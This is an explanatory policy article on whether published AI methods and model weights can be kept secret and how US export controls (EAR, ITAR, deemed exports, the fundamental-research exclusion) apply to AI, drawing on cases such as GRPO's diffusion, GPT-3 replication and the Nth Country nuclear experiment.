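# Whether published AI algorithms and model weights can be kept secret, and what this means for export controls

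## What an AI system is made of, and what export controls can cover

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to arms and to civilian products with military uses, and in recent years the United States in particular has tried to extend them to artificial intelligence (AI). Critics often argue that these controls come too late, because researchers publish AI methods and developers post trained models on the internet for anyone to download.

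People who say that AI cannot be kept secret may mean any of three things. The most modest is that nobody can recall every copy of something already public. The evidence for this is what happened when owners tried to withdraw a paper, a program or a model. The claim applies only to material that has been published, so the release of one model does not show whether its developer can keep the next one secret.

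People who have the published material may still be unable to use it. A method may require thousands of chips, or the publication may leave out details that took its inventors months to work out. To test whether access is enough, one has to look at what outsiders have built from the material and what else they needed.

A control can be worth having even if it only delays a rival or raises the rival's costs. Whether it is worth having depends on lead time, meaning how long the holder of a capability has it before a rival does, and on the burden the control places on the people who obey it. The boldest objection is that controls are pointless because published work cannot be recalled. Tech Policy Press reports a common argument of this kind about safety rules, that there is no use in imposing them on models anyone can download. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy,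 expresses broader doubt that the United States can still preserve its lead by controlling access to a few key technologies. Someone could accept that published work is beyond recall and easy to use, and still favour controls on unpublished work.

### The parts of a model, from idea to use

Much of the confusion about export controls on AI comes from treating AI as one thing. In a 2026 guide to these controls, Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) divides model development into four stages: setting the model's goals, gathering and preparing data, choosing a learning method, and training the model.

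Once the company has settled on that goal, it needs training data, the examples from which the model will learn. In this case, the data consist of large amounts of text and computer code, which staff have to collect, clean and sometimes label. The result is a set of files that may be very large but can be copied exactly.

The company also needs an algorithm, the procedure for building and training the model. An algorithm is an idea that people can publish in a paper, write on a whiteboard or keep in their heads, and anyone who understands it has it. Brockmann notes that the basic learning algorithms are usually open source and widely shared. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and that papers leave out, is harder to copy. Engineers turn the algorithm into code, the written instructions that a computer can follow, which is also stored as a file.

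Training takes compute, the processing power that chips supply. The training program gives the model a piece of text, checks how well it predicted what came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Chips are physical objects, so a factory has to make each one, and each can be in only one country at a time. They are the only part of the system that a customs officer could find in a shipment.

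A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern models with public weights, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, and says that releasing them lets others reuse, modify or adapt the model. The weights, the architecture (the plan of how the numbers connect) and some code are enough to run the model. The weights hold the result of all the spending on data, staff and chips, but a trillion of them, at two bytes each, make a two-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive.

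After training, the company can publish the weights, which makes the chatbot an open-weight model, or keep them and sell access, which makes it a closed-weight model. Customers of a closed-weight model send questions over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the answers. These customers are buying a service and never hold the model. The company can cut them off at any time, but it cannot take back the answers it has already sent.

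### How export controls work

Export controls usually start with a list of products described in technical terms. An exporter whose product fits a description may need a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. Many listed products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main United States rules for dual-use products. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, applies the regulations to everything in the United States, to American products wherever they are, and to some foreign products made with American technology. Most of these products need no licence for most destinations. The most important ones are on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems.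 Each category has separate groups for equipment, production equipment, materials, software and technology.

Weapons come under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. ITAR covers the items on the US Munitions List and "defense services", such as helping a foreign person develop one of those items. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, an American who used an AI system to help a foreign person design a better weapon would need authorisation, even if no control applied to the AI system itself.

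Other countries have their own export control laws, and many base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which conventional arms and dual-use products to control. Each state writes the controls into its national law and interprets them for itself. According to Brockmann, these interpretations differ, and many states are unsure how the agreed standards apply to AI.

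A government can also restrict exports to a particular buyer or for a particular use, even if the product is not on a control list. BIS keeps an Entity List of restricted buyers, which includes the Chinese AI chip company Cambricon. The American "catch-all" controls, which date from the early 1990s, restrict uses. According to CSET, they forbid exporting any product without a license if the exporter knows that it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability that it will, or if they deliberately avoid finding out.

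If the exporter has no such knowledge, BIS can supply it by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that previously didn't require one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly, and privately, to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. In June 2026 the department sent one to the American AI developer Anthropic about two of its newest models, Fable and Mythos.

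One American control applies to what Americans do, whatever product is involved. CSET points out that US citizens, residents and companies may not support the making of such weapons anywhere in the world, even if all the software involved is foreign or open source. This matters for the cat-out-of-the-bag argument because publishing a model generally takes it outside the EAR but does not free an American to help a foreign weapons programme use it. American law mostly does not reach a foreigner abroad who uses foreign-made or published material with no American involved.

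### "Technology", "required" and "specially designed"

Whether a list covers some part of an AI system often turns on three terms, all of them older than modern AI.

In export law, *technology* means information. BIS's *Part 772* defines it as information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item, and the Wassenaar definition is similar. A jet engine, for example, is a "commodity", while the instructions for casting its blades are technology. The American regulations do not cover information that is not necessary for any of these purposes.

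Both definitions give examples of the forms technology can take, including blueprints, diagrams, formulae and "models". Brockmann thinks that the Wassenaar wording could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models. The law firm Mayer Brown is more cautious about the American text. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, well before anyone had today's AI models in mind, and that the letter to Anthropic did not identify any item for which the company's models were necessary. The second point matters more because the examples are open-ended. A trained model could count as technology whatever "models" meant in 1996, but only if it helps people develop, produce or use some item.

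The word *required* further limits what the controls cover. Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for bringing a product up to the controlled level. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with techniques A, B and C, and adding D and E raises the speed to the controlled level. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer also needed A, B and C to build the product. A general learning algorithm is like A, B and C. Brockmann concludes that such algorithms would in most cases not count as required, even where the finished model is controlled, because they have so many other applications.

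The term *specially designed* similarly limits which software and components are controlled. (The Wassenaar lists use "specially designed or modified".) BIS illustrates the term with a garage door opener and a control list entry for devices that set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal that makes another device act, and somebody could wire it to a bomb. But it is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is shorter and its coding weaker than detonating equipment usually needs. A transmitter with long range and signals specific to blasting caps would qualify. BIS also exempts software developed for general purposes, with no particular controlled product in mind, if documents from the time show this.

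These tests suit a program that steers a missile, but they suit a chatbot badly because it can do thousands of things and isn't peculiarly responsible for any of them. A general-purpose model can therefore fall outside the older controls even if its developer has kept every part of it secret. This obstacle is separate from the cat-out-of-the-bag argument, since it would remain even if AI companies stopped publishing. A government can avoid it by adding AI to the control list explicitly, as the Commerce Department did for some model weights in January 2025. But Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, also of SIPRI, find in *The Militarization of Technology* (2025) that states are often unwilling to control technologies in wide commercial use, and prefer to wait for broad international agreement before adding new controls.

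The parts of the chatbot therefore stand in quite different positions under American law:

| Part | Nearest legal category | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Technology | Outside the controls if published; if secret, often too general to be "required" |
| Code | Software | General-purpose code can escape "specially designed" |
| Training data | Possibly technology | Depends on how closely its makers shaped it to a controlled use |
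| Compute | Commodity | The list has entries for advanced chips |
| Weights | Technology, under the January 2025 rule | Still in the regulations in August 2026, but the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing the rule |
| Paid access | Unsettled | Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions that remote use of software is not an export; the 2026 letter to Anthropic treated it as one |

Even clear export rules are hard to enforce for weights, code and data. Chips have to be physically moved across a border, but these files almost always travel over a network, where export authorities cannot easily see them. Brockmann writes that officials have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

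### Deemed exports

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and it can happen through a conversation or by letting someone look at the technology. *Deemed Export*, a New Mexico Consortium guide for research staff, gives the example of an American who shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in the United States, which the law treats as sending it to China. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justifies the rule on the ground that nothing discloses sensitive know-how more effectively than working side by side.

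These rules affect AI laboratories because they employ many foreign nationals. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. For other foreign nationals, the employer needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would require one. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain as British. ITAR is stricter because it counts a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

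The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which machines run. Giving a foreign colleague in a laboratory access to model weights can therefore be an export if the law classifies the weights as technology, but might not be if it classifies them as ready-to-run software.

These questions stayed theoretical for most AI work, which the list did not cover, until the letter to Anthropic arrived on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. An ordinary deemed-export rule would have treated a Canadian engineer differently from a Chinese one, but the letter did not. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched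 both models off for everybody. Two weeks later a second letter let its foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

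## How AI methods spread through papers, theses, code and people

The letter to Anthropic concerned two finished models. A foreign company that loses access to an American model can try to train its own, and much of what it needs to know is public. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) pointed out that many of the core algorithms in AI software are decades old and were published openly. He thought new controls on untrained algorithms and general-purpose AI software were unlikely to succeed. But the company also needs code, settings, engineering skill and knowledge of what has already failed, and these spread less easily.

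### From a paper to a working system

An example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2024. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. GRPO rates each answer by comparing it with the model's other answers to the same question, an idea short enough to state in one sentence.

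The equation is short too. The model writes a group of answers, a program gives each one a score *r*, and the method computes an "advantage" *A* for it:

*A* = (*r* − the group's mean score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. GRPO uses less memory than the method it replaced because it doesn't need a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer should score.

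A conference paper normally explains its method and reports the results. Many authors also release their code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to sort 687 papers from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Of these, 33 per cent came with code, data and weights, and another 44 per cent came with code and data but no weights. Only 13 per cent had data but no code.

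Using a method also requires choosing settings, such as how fast to adjust the model's numbers, how many answers to put in a group and when to stop. Papers give some of these and leave out others. Salunkhe and colleagues studied 100 papers closely and could take the amount of computing needed directly from only 20 of them. Missing details can greatly affect results. In March 2025 a team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied GRPO to a starting model that DeepSeek had also used, and scored 30 points on a mathematics test where DeepSeek had scored 47. The team needed four techniques of its own to reach 50, and it published those too.

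To train a model at full scale, engineers also have to split it across thousands of chips, keep every chip supplied with data, notice when one fails, and decide whether a sudden jump in errors will pass or whether to go back to a saved copy. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) treats compute as the main determinant of what a model can do, but warns that large training runs also need talented researchers, so a stock of chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

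Papers seldom report failed attempts, since journals and conferences rarely reward them. Usually only the people who did the work know what failed. An exception is DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, which has a short section on two approaches that the company tried without success. Readers could then skip both, or at least try them knowing that they had failed for DeepSeek.

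A doctoral thesis contains more detail than a conference paper but still leaves a lot out. The student has no tight page limit and has to satisfy examiners, so a thesis tends to include full derivations, background chapters, and experiments cut from the published papers. John Schulman's 2016 thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, brought together his papers on reinforcement learning, including one on a method from which GRPO descends, and explained their background. Universities usually put theses online, and export controls generally do not cover them because they are published work. Theses are less useful for learning to train models at full scale, because few universities have thousands of chips for a student to practise on.

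Knowledge that isn't in papers, theses or code travels with people. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, gave two examples: the skill of fitting software and hardware together, and the intuition, built over years of research, for where the next breakthrough may lie. A government that wants to control this knowledge has to control where researchers go and whom they talk to. At the time, more than half of the top AI researchers in the United States were foreign nationals, with the largest group from China. Leung and colleagues warned that if controls drove these researchers away, they would take their skills to America's competitors.

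### Methods cross borders in both directions

GRPO descends from trust region policy optimization, which Schulman and his colleagues at Berkeley, in California, published in 2015. That method limits how far each round of training can change the model, so that one bad round does not ruin it. In July 2017 Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published a simpler version, proximal policy optimization, and OpenAI released code for it. DeepSeek took this version, removed the second model and published the result as GRPO. American developers were using GRPO within months of R1's release in January 2025. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained a model with it by March, and the chip company Nvidia did so that spring.

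If American rules had somehow kept the 2017 method inside the country, DeepSeek might have lost time, but American developers would have had no GRPO to borrow. Schulman moved to Anthropic in 2024 and to Thinking Machines Lab, another American AI company, in 2025, taking his experience with him each time.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. Researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto proposed the idea in 1991, and Google researchers applied it at large scale in 2017. The French company Mistral released the weights of a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. A month later, DeepSeek published a variant with many small experts and a few shared ones that are always active.

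The Chinese company Alibaba uses a similar arrangement in Qwen3.8, released in August 2026. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, each of these layers has 512 experts, and the model uses ten of them at a time, plus one shared expert. As a result, only 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion numbers are active at once. Three quarters of its layers also use Gated DeltaNet, a technique for handling long texts that researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in December 2024.

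### How long imitators took

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing the design of its language model GPT-3, but it did not release the weights. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) covers what happened next, using nine models, including GPT-3. For each model, Cottier estimated the computing cost and team size, and examined what had helped or hindered its developers. Many of his figures are best guesses.

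The British laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but did not announce it for another year. Cottier counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 if it had the same architecture, was trained from scratch, and scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. The first model to meet these criteria was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to copy GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

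Compute was the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities estimated that it cost about 16 times as much as labour in the average project. Meta spent much less than OpenAI, an estimated $6 million for all its training runs against $49 million for GPT-3, partly because it had newer chips and more public software. The next obstacle was a shortage of people who had trained large models before, though money could partly make up for this. A group with about $2 million for compute would have needed the staff and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories, because it had no money to spare for mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience between them could have done it. Data and algorithms were not serious obstacles, since data was cheap by comparison and most of the insights had become public.

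OpenAI's richest competitors, such as DeepMind and Google, already had the chips, data and engineers. In Cottier's view, they had not realised how useful models like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. OpenAI revealed this by announcing its results, and would have done so even if the paper had contained no technical detail.

Something similar happened with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the training method and hid the raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model online by 20 November. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper.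 R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics tests.

It would be wrong to conclude from these two cases that copying had become five times faster. GPT-3's imitators had to pay for a huge training run, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong base model and needed only to train it further. By its own figures, the further training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the final run of the base model. It had also published GRPO seven months before the o1 preview appeared. DeepSeek could learn from o1 that the approach worked, but it already had much of the method. (OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used distillation, meaning that it trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.)

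The most recent comparison is with Qwen3.8, which Alibaba released about two months after the US government's letter on Fable 5. In Qwen's results, Qwen3.8-Max scored well above Fable 5 on a test of following instructions, 82.8 to 63.5, but well below it on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, 73.5 to 88.8. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*, the team attributes the model's ability to keep working on long tasks to a much larger set of simulated tasks in reinforcement learning, with added workflows that last several days. A competitor who reads this learns what to try, but still has to build the simulated tasks. The scores don't show how much Alibaba owed to published methods, its own research or distillation.

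### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

People argued about whether published knowledge is enough to reproduce a technology long before the debate over AI, and the most famous test involved nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country could become a nuclear power. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left.

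According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, the physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could guide them through facial expressions. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler Hiroshima design, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and finished after about three years. One of them later recalled a Livermore weapons designer telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) summarizes the official finding that essentially no secrets were left in designing nuclear weapons.

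Nobody built the bomb, however. Two Livermore physicists critiqued the design in a document that is now heavily censored, and the Nuclear Museum notes that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the young physicists' results. The laboratory had also picked its recruits carefully. Its staff placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Making the plutonium would also have cost more than designing the bomb. The project's planners estimated that the necessary reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

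MacKenzie and Spinardi made the best-known case on the other side in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that bomb designers depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that if a whole generation retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be, in a sense, uninvented. As evidence, MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that one designer tried to write all he knew into a classified textbook and gave up. Other designers thought a new recruit with a physics background needed five years to become useful.

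Livermore's early history supports them. When the laboratory opened in 1952, staff with clearance could read all the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, where the first bombs had been made. Its first two tests still failed, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project.

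Neither example isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar type of bomb and the Soviets had to create an entire nuclear industry as well as work out the design. MacKenzie also admits that the first tests of the later nuclear powers all seem to have worked, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters less. Dennis probably takes the most sensible view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal. A weapons programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but the lack of it is unlikely to stop the programme.

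In AI, as with the nuclear bomb, design costs less than the physical inputs, which are chips for AI and plutonium for the bomb. But the missing know-how should be easier to recover in AI. Livermore's recruits could only calculate whether their bomb would work, whereas an AI researcher can test a small version of a new method within hours. This advantage shrinks at full scale, where a single trial can cost millions of dollars.

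Much of what an AI company knows is also not tacit in the strict sense. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A machinist's feel for metal may be impossible to write down, but an AI company's settings, training code and records of failed runs are already in files that the company doesn't publish. A spy who copied those files might get more from them than the Soviets got from Fuchs. An employee who remembers the main points could take some of the same knowledge to another company.

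Know-how can also become part of a tool. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. AI developers have done much the same by releasing software libraries that handle most of the routine work of training. Rethink Priorities ranked open-source tools for large-scale training third among the things that had sped up GPT-3's imitators, after publicity about GPT-3 and sponsored compute. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, small models and tools spread first and make the large model easier to build. Anyone who wants to slow the spread of a model would therefore have to consider these as well as its weights and algorithm.

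### Laboratories publish less than they did

Companies have become more careful about what they publish. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google patented parts of it, but nobody paid to use it, the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in 许's article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026). By 2020, laboratories were delaying papers. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thought both delays probably slowed imitators significantly.

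Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest measure of the change, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, models and business. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Part of the drop is because the researchers made the test harder, and many of its questions have nothing to do with training methods. It is more telling that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 even though they release model weights, so releasing weights does not make a company open in other ways.

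许 describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues examined the scientific publication records of all 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than a billion dollars at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a paper. Of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, eight had five or more papers that met the study's standard. These numbers make the companies look more secretive than they are, because the study left out the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies now announce most of their work. But no reviewer can require a company to reveal more in a blog post than it chooses to.

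Stan (October 2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators published about them, because they were worried about trade secrets.

### AI agents that rebuild results from papers

While companies have been publishing less, AI agents have become much better at working from what is published. In PaperBench, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent at the time scored 21 per cent. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen reported results on an easier version of the test, which grades the code without running it to check the results. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5 and Fable 5 88.8. These scores can't be compared with the 21 per cent, but Alibaba's previous model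 scored only 64.8 on the same easier version.

Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents a harder task, which was to run an experiment from each of 100 papers and get the number its authors reported. With the authors' code, data and weights, the best agent succeeded for 41 per cent of papers. The best success rate was 27 per cent without the weights and 15 per cent without the code. For comparison, they mention a human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 other papers without the authors' code. None of the four agents used the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which would probably do better.

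Failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of the computing time allowed, so most agents stopped with plenty left. Their most common mistake was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced researcher would know to check, which is a small piece of tacit knowledge.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to give agents this kind of knowledge directly. They divide what papers omit into three types. Authors leave out some details because they assume readers know the earlier work, and an agent can find these in the code of the cited papers. Others emerge only when someone runs the program and sees what goes wrong. The third type is habits shared across a research community, which an agent can learn by comparing many similar projects. Using a separate procedure for each type, the agents came within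 about 10 per cent of the original performance on average across 40 papers.

This is good evidence that agents can recover a lot of what papers leave out, but Li and colleagues count a detail as tacit knowledge only if an agent could work it out from other papers, other people's code and its own trial runs. Their definition therefore excludes anything an agent could never recover this way. The method also depends on other researchers having released their code, so agents will have less to learn from if laboratories stop releasing code for their best methods.

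So agents probably reduce the need for tacit knowledge, at least for small experiments. They do this largely by replacing experience with trial and error, which takes chips. These tests provide little evidence about training at full scale. Salunkhe and colleagues limited the work on each paper to 96 hours on a single advanced chip, or the equivalent, while a leading model needs thousands of chips for weeks or months. A rival with good agents and few chips could therefore reproduce many papers and still be unable to train such a model.

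### Which advances mattered, and who else would have found them

The record up to 2023 suggests that most progress did not come from a long series of small tricks, which a company could have kept secret to stay well ahead of its rivals. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the gains came from by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements were individually worth less than a factor of two.

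Two changes were worth far more: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which DeepMind published in 2022. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the first at a factor of 352 and the second at 3.7. Multiplied together, these make about 1,300, out of a total factor of 3,360 that they could account for. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to compare factors that multiply, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the total.

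Both methods were published, so anyone could use them, but a developer with few chips gets much less out of them than Google does. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, and its advantage kept growing with scale.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and the larger figures are extrapolations. The analysis stops in 2023 and covers only the first stage of training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1. It also can't measure the effect of methods that companies have kept secret, which may account for a larger share of the progress since 2023.

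But other people may discover a secret method independently. Rethink Priorities found little sign of this among GPT-3's imitators, who mostly built on what OpenAI had published. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had kept its results to itself, someone else would have built a model as capable as GPT-3, or found the pattern of improvement with size that inspired it, about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. That estimate applies to a time when few companies were training models that large. DeepSeek's work on GRPO before o1 suggests that by 2024 several groups were already moving towards reasoning models. A secret is likely to last for less time when more well-funded teams are working on the same problem.

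AI itself may shorten the time further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. AI that does research could also help a rival rediscover what Anthropic keeps secret, if the rival has enough chips to run the experiments.

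## Why the law leaves published research alone

As AI companies publish less, American export controls can cover more of their work. With a few exceptions, the EAR exclude published research, so the government can control a training method that a company keeps secret but not the same method in a public paper. The company largely decides whether its method can be controlled, because it generally needs no licence to publish.

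Under section 734.7 of the regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). It can be published through a subscription that anyone can buy, an open library, a conference open to interested members of the public, or a public website.

Section 734.8 of BIS's rules, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes unpublished results of fundamental research from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Applied research, such as work on making training cheaper, can qualify, even at a company.

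### A thesis, from draft to download

A doctoral student in California who is writing a thesis on a new way to train language models can send draft chapters to a supervisor in Beijing without a licence, because she intends to publish them and has not agreed to withhold anything. Section 734.7 also covers manuscripts, data sets and algorithms that an author sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, if the author intends them to become public once accepted. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental even if no journal accepts it.

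These rules protect a researcher's results but not everything she uses to get them. If a company lends her controlled, unpublished code, that code stays under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and she may need a licence to show it to her supervisor.

Whether a student's thesis stays outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) during a publication embargo depends on who can stop its publication. A company that sponsors her research may briefly delay the thesis to protect a patent, or check that she hasn't accidentally included its secrets. But under University of California guidance, the research is no longer fundamental if the sponsor can use its review to decide whether to withhold the results. The draft then comes under the EAR, although the student doesn't always need a licence. If the sponsor later lifts its restriction, the exclusion for fundamental research applies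 again. Section 734.8 does not mention an embargo that the student chooses herself, perhaps to turn the thesis into a book. She would probably keep the exclusion, since she still intends to publish and nobody is stopping her.

The thesis becomes published when the university puts it in a library open to the public or posts it on a public website. Putting it in a digital archive that only staff and students can open does not count as publication.

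A researcher does not have to ask the government's permission at any stage of publishing her work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Questions and Answers—Technology and Software Subject to the EAR* (2001) dealt with a scientist who wanted to send a foreign journal a paper on a subject that normally required a licence for every country except Canada. The scientist needed no licence, because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public.

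### Code, data and weights

The same tests apply to the student's other files. Her code is published if she puts it in a public repository. A data set is published if anyone can download or buy it, but not if she gives it only to people who promise not to pass it on.

Section 734.7 does not mention model weights, so they fall under its general test. Weights count as published if anyone may download and copy them, but not if they go only to approved applicants who agree not to share them, even if thousands of people have them. Models that anyone may copy but that the developer forbids people to use in certain ways probably count as published too, because the test concerns restrictions on sharing. The January 2025 rule on model weights also excluded published weights.

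Since 2020, BIS has made an exception for certain files used to make guns. If such a file is ready to go straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, BIS controls it even after someone posts it online. An article explaining how the gun works is still outside the EAR. Weights are more like the printer file than the article, since a computer can run them without anyone understanding them. BIS could probably write a similar exception for weights without waiting for Congress, but it would have to defend it in court.

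The rules for weapons are stricter. The law firm Centre Law Group explains in *Publication is not a Panacea* that publishing information does not free it from ITAR unless the release follows ITAR's own rules or the State Department explicitly authorises it. A student who trained a model to guide missiles could not escape the controls by posting it.

Other countries have similar exclusions. SIPRI notes that international standards generally exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". The Wassenaar definition of basic research is narrower than the American definition of fundamental research because it leaves out work aimed mainly at a practical goal. A European student with a new training method might therefore have to rely on the public-domain exemption, which applies only once the work is public.

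### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The American policy dates from the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego, days before it opened. The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, that autumn.

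The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of useful American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. Far more came from spying and from purchases of equipment, both legal and illegal. Secrecy would also slow American scientists, who learned from one another's papers and from foreign colleagues. The panel therefore recommended that the United States seek security mainly by staying ahead.

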